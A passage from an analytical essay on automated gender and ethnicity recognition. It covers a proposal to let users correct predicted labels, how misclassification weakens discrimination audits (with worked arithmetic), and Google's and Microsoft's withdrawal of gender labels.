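Quaresmini and Zanotti neither defend gender recognition nor call for a ban, which they think may be hard to achieve. They propose that users should have the last word, as they would with a polite stranger. Their system works as follows:

1. The user gives the app a picture of his or her face, and a neural network predicts a gender.
2. The app shows the prediction and asks the user to enter the right label if it is wrong.
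3. The user has five seconds. If the user leaves the field blank or doesn't answer in time, the app treats the prediction as confirmed.
4. If the user enters "man", "woman" or "non-binary", this replaces the prediction. If the user enters anything else, the prediction stands.
5. The app then uses the resulting label, for example to open one section of an online clothes shop.

The third and fourth steps can leave wrong labels in place. Someone who types "agender" keeps the software's label unless the developer has added that word to the list. If the software mislabels 5 of 100 users and only 3 of those 5 respond in time, 2 wrong labels remain, and they look as if the users had approved them. Quaresmini and Zanotti have built a prototype, but they report no test with users, so nobody knows how many people would respond.

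Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the objection that the app could just ask users their gender. They largely concede that their system is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, but they accept this for the sake of fairness. Asking would be fair too. If the classifier is right about 97 of 100 users, it saves 97 people from tapping an answer, but all 100 have to show their faces. A question that users could skip would also work for non-binary people from the first day, whereas the classifier starts with an accuracy of zero for them because its training data contain only men and women.

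They also think the corrections could be useful as training data, if users agree. This might help the systems recognize trans men, for example, but probably not non-binary people, who don't share a common appearance.

They also warn that labels go out of date, and suggest that the usefulness U of such a system changes over time t as

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

where A is its accuracy and L is how incomplete its list of labels has become. If accuracy rose from 90% to 95% while incompleteness doubled, usefulness would fall by almost half. Quaresmini and Zanotti have not tested the formula, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure L.

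### What about a passer-by?

The proposal doesn't work for the woman on the shopping street, because she never sees the prediction and so can't object to it. If the operator installed the system unchanged, it would record her silence as agreement after five seconds. Quaresmini and Zanotti say their proposal is realistic only in apps on phones and similar devices.

To give someone a real chance to correct a label, the operator would have to show it to them, perhaps on a screen that other people can also see. For a transgender woman, this could be worse than a wrong entry in a database. The operator would also have to make sure that the correction came from her and not from someone else, which means following her through the crowd or identifying her. A system that only counts people needs to do neither, so correcting the label would intrude on her privacy more than being counted does.

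An advertising screen could offer a button labelled "show me something else". This would let a viewer replace an advertisement that was wrong for her, but the screen might as well let everyone choose and do without the camera.

Letting people correct their labels also fails when much depends on the label. Someone whom a police camera labels Uyghur has good reason to say he is Han whether or not he is, so the officer has good reason to doubt him. Quaresmini and Zanotti see a milder form of this problem in a machine that sells women cheaper bus tickets, because a man could "correct" his label to get the discount. They conclude that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who gets a service or an advantage. So they propose correction only where a wrong label does relatively little harm, though being misgendered can still hurt. They also acknowledge that it may be unjust to make the people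 who suffer most from such mistakes correct them.

### Restricting what the labels are for

Their rule about services and advantages is one version of a third position, which is to permit or forbid the software depending on its use. The rule would have forbidden Giggle's selfie check. But read literally, it would allow a police alert, because being stopped in the street is neither the loss of a service nor a missed advantage. A better rule would also forbid using the label to put anyone at a disadvantage.

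The main argument for keeping some uses is that people who test other software for discrimination need group labels. To find out whether a program that screens job applicants rejects more women, a researcher has to know which applicants are women. Partnership on AI's *AI bias is putting LGBTQIA people at risk* describes the difficulty of making algorithms fair while keeping data private. Both aims protect the same people, but checking for fairness requires collecting information about them, which reduces their privacy.

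Datta and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they tested how image generators change a face when someone asks for it to look, say, Hispanic or gay. They needed about as many men as women among their 1,002 artificial faces, so they added a small classification layer to CLIP, the free image model described earlier, and used it to sort the faces by apparent gender. They call such labels noisy and used them only to balance the collection, so the sorting probably harmed no one.

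Supporters of a ban can reply that an audit doesn't need a classifier to supply the labels. Buolamwini and Gebru did without one, as did Scheuerman and colleagues. Even with a large collection, a researcher who only wants to know its composition can label a random sample by hand. Labelling 10,000 pictures at five seconds each takes about 14 hours and gives the share of women to within about one percentage point. Sampling works less well for small groups, since a group that makes up 1% of the collection would appear only about 100 times. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to balance the whole collection, because that requires a label for every picture.

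Keyes recommends using what people say about themselves, such as the pronouns in their profiles, or asking them. These self-reported labels are better evidence of identity, but they are missing for everyone who stays silent. Transgender people in hostile places have good reason to stay silent, and a file that lists them is dangerous if it leaks. An audit for discrimination may also need labels for how others perceive people instead, as the first section explained.

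### What wrong labels do to an audit

Wrong labels usually make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose a program rejects a share r_W of women and r_M of men, and a classifier has sorted the applicants. Of the people it labels female, a share a really are women, and of those it labels male, a share b really are men. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with who gets rejected, the rejection rates in the two labelled groups are

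labelled female: a × r_W + (1 − a) × r_M

labelled male: b × r_M + (1 − b) × r_W

and the difference between them is

(a + b − 1) × (r_W − r_M)

With perfect labels, a + b − 1 is 1 and the audit finds the true gap. If the labels are right 90% of the time in both groups, a + b − 1 is 0.8. An audit of a program that rejects 30% of women and 20% of men would then find rejection rates of 29% and 21%, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the true 10.

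Real labels can be less accurate. Keyes quotes a study of Twitter users that compared the software's labels with words in people's profiles. Of 2,433 users who called themselves, for example, "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82% as female. Of 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "father", it labelled 86% as male. If it gave the rest of each group the opposite label, a would be about 0.875 and b about 0.80, and a gap of 10 points would shrink to 6.7.

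For a small group, the loss is much greater. In the street example from the first section, only 32% of the people labelled as members of the ethnic group belonged to it, while more than 99% of those labelled as non-members were labelled correctly. An audit with these labels would show a difference of about 3 points instead of 10. In a sample of a few hundred people, chance could easily hide a difference of that size, and the company might conclude that its program was fair.

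An auditor can correct this by asking some of the people how they describe themselves, estimating a and b from their answers, and dividing the gap by a + b − 1. The auditor still has to ask some people, but fewer than without the classifier.

The repair fails if the classifier's mistakes are connected with the discrimination. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and that the program rejects 20% of the men, 20% of the 900 women with long hair and 60% of the 100 women with short hair, which is 24% of women overall. If the classifier labels all the short-haired women as men, the audit will show that the program rejected 20% of "women" and 23.6% of "men". The program will appear to favour women slightly, because the women it treated worst were counted as men. This is a risk because gender classifiers make more mistakes with short-haired women, and a screening program that uses pictures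 may rely on the same features.

Classifiers are useful in an audit mainly as a supplement to self-reported labels, and a law can allow this use, as the European one does. But a program that labels a test collection can also label people on a street. Inspectors can't see what an operator intends to do with the program, but they can check whether a camera sends out ethnicity labels or whether its recordings can be searched by ethnicity.

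### What companies and journals withdrew

Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in February 2020, and the service has since labelled everyone a "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, the company said that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels conflicted with its principle of avoiding unfair bias. Google told developers about the change by email, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020).

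Microsoft followed in June 2022, when its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company would retire functions that "purport to infer" emotions and traits such as gender, age, hair and make-up. How's *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* reports that new customers lost access at once and existing ones on 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept the functions that find a face and check whether it is blurred or wears glasses.

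Amazon and Face++ have not followed. In July 2026, *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* still listed gender recognition among the features of both companies' services.

The two withdrawals were also only partial. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi, general models that the companies released later, labelled gender correctly more than 95% of the time in the tests described earlier. If gender can't be inferred from appearance, as Google said, Gemini shouldn't label it either. The companies may see a difference between a service that automatically labels gender in every picture and a model that does so when asked.

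Blocking an image model from guessing people's sexual orientation doesn't remove its stereotypes about gay and straight people. Datta and colleagues asked Google's and OpenAI's image models whether a person in a picture was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to say. But when asked to make a person look gay or straight, Google's model refused at most about 0.1% of the requests, and OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the collection of faces. Other software could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, so the models had drawn the two groups differently.

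Researchers have also tried to get scientific papers retracted. In 2019, several asked the publisher Wiley to retract a 2018 paper on software trained to tell Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. Wiley at first replied that the paper was about a technology, not its application. This is a weak defence for a classifier of Uyghur faces, given what the Chinese police were ordering at the time. But journals usually retract papers because of faulty data or missing consent, so their procedures are poorly suited to objections about the purpose of research.

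Papers that claim to recognise criminals by their faces have met more resistance. Stark and Hutson list a 2020 paper on detecting "criminal tendency" as retracted. According to Leufer, more than 1,000 experts signed a letter against another, arguing that any such system would be racially biased because the category of "criminality" is itself racially biased, and that greater accuracy could not change this.

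### Do withdrawals matter if the models are free?

Such restrictions matter little to someone who is determined to classify people. Datta and colleagues needed only CLIP and one small added layer to sort faces by gender, and a police force can hire people who can do this. Retracting a paper doesn't remove its method from the copies people have already downloaded, and a Uyghur classifier uses standard techniques anyway. Labelled faces are harder to get, but the Chinese police have plenty.

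Withdrawals can have more effect on developers who have little need for gender recognition. Leufer points out that when cloud services include gender as a basic feature, developers have an incentive to build it into their apps. The developer of a photo app may store the gender of every face just because the service supplies it. If the service stops supplying it, the developer has to find, connect and maintain another model, and many won't do that.

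One drawback is that customers who want the label may switch to a worse classifier. When Microsoft improved its service after the 2017 audit, customers could get the new version from Microsoft, but an old copy of a free model keeps its error rates for as long as somebody uses it. Outside researchers can test a well-known commercial service and publish the results, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but they can't easily find out which free model a shop has installed.

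A legal ban on certain uses has the advantage of applying wherever the software came from. A shop in the EU that labels its visitors by race breaks the law whether it bought the classifier or downloaded it. The authorities still have to find out, which is harder when no supplier has a list of customers.
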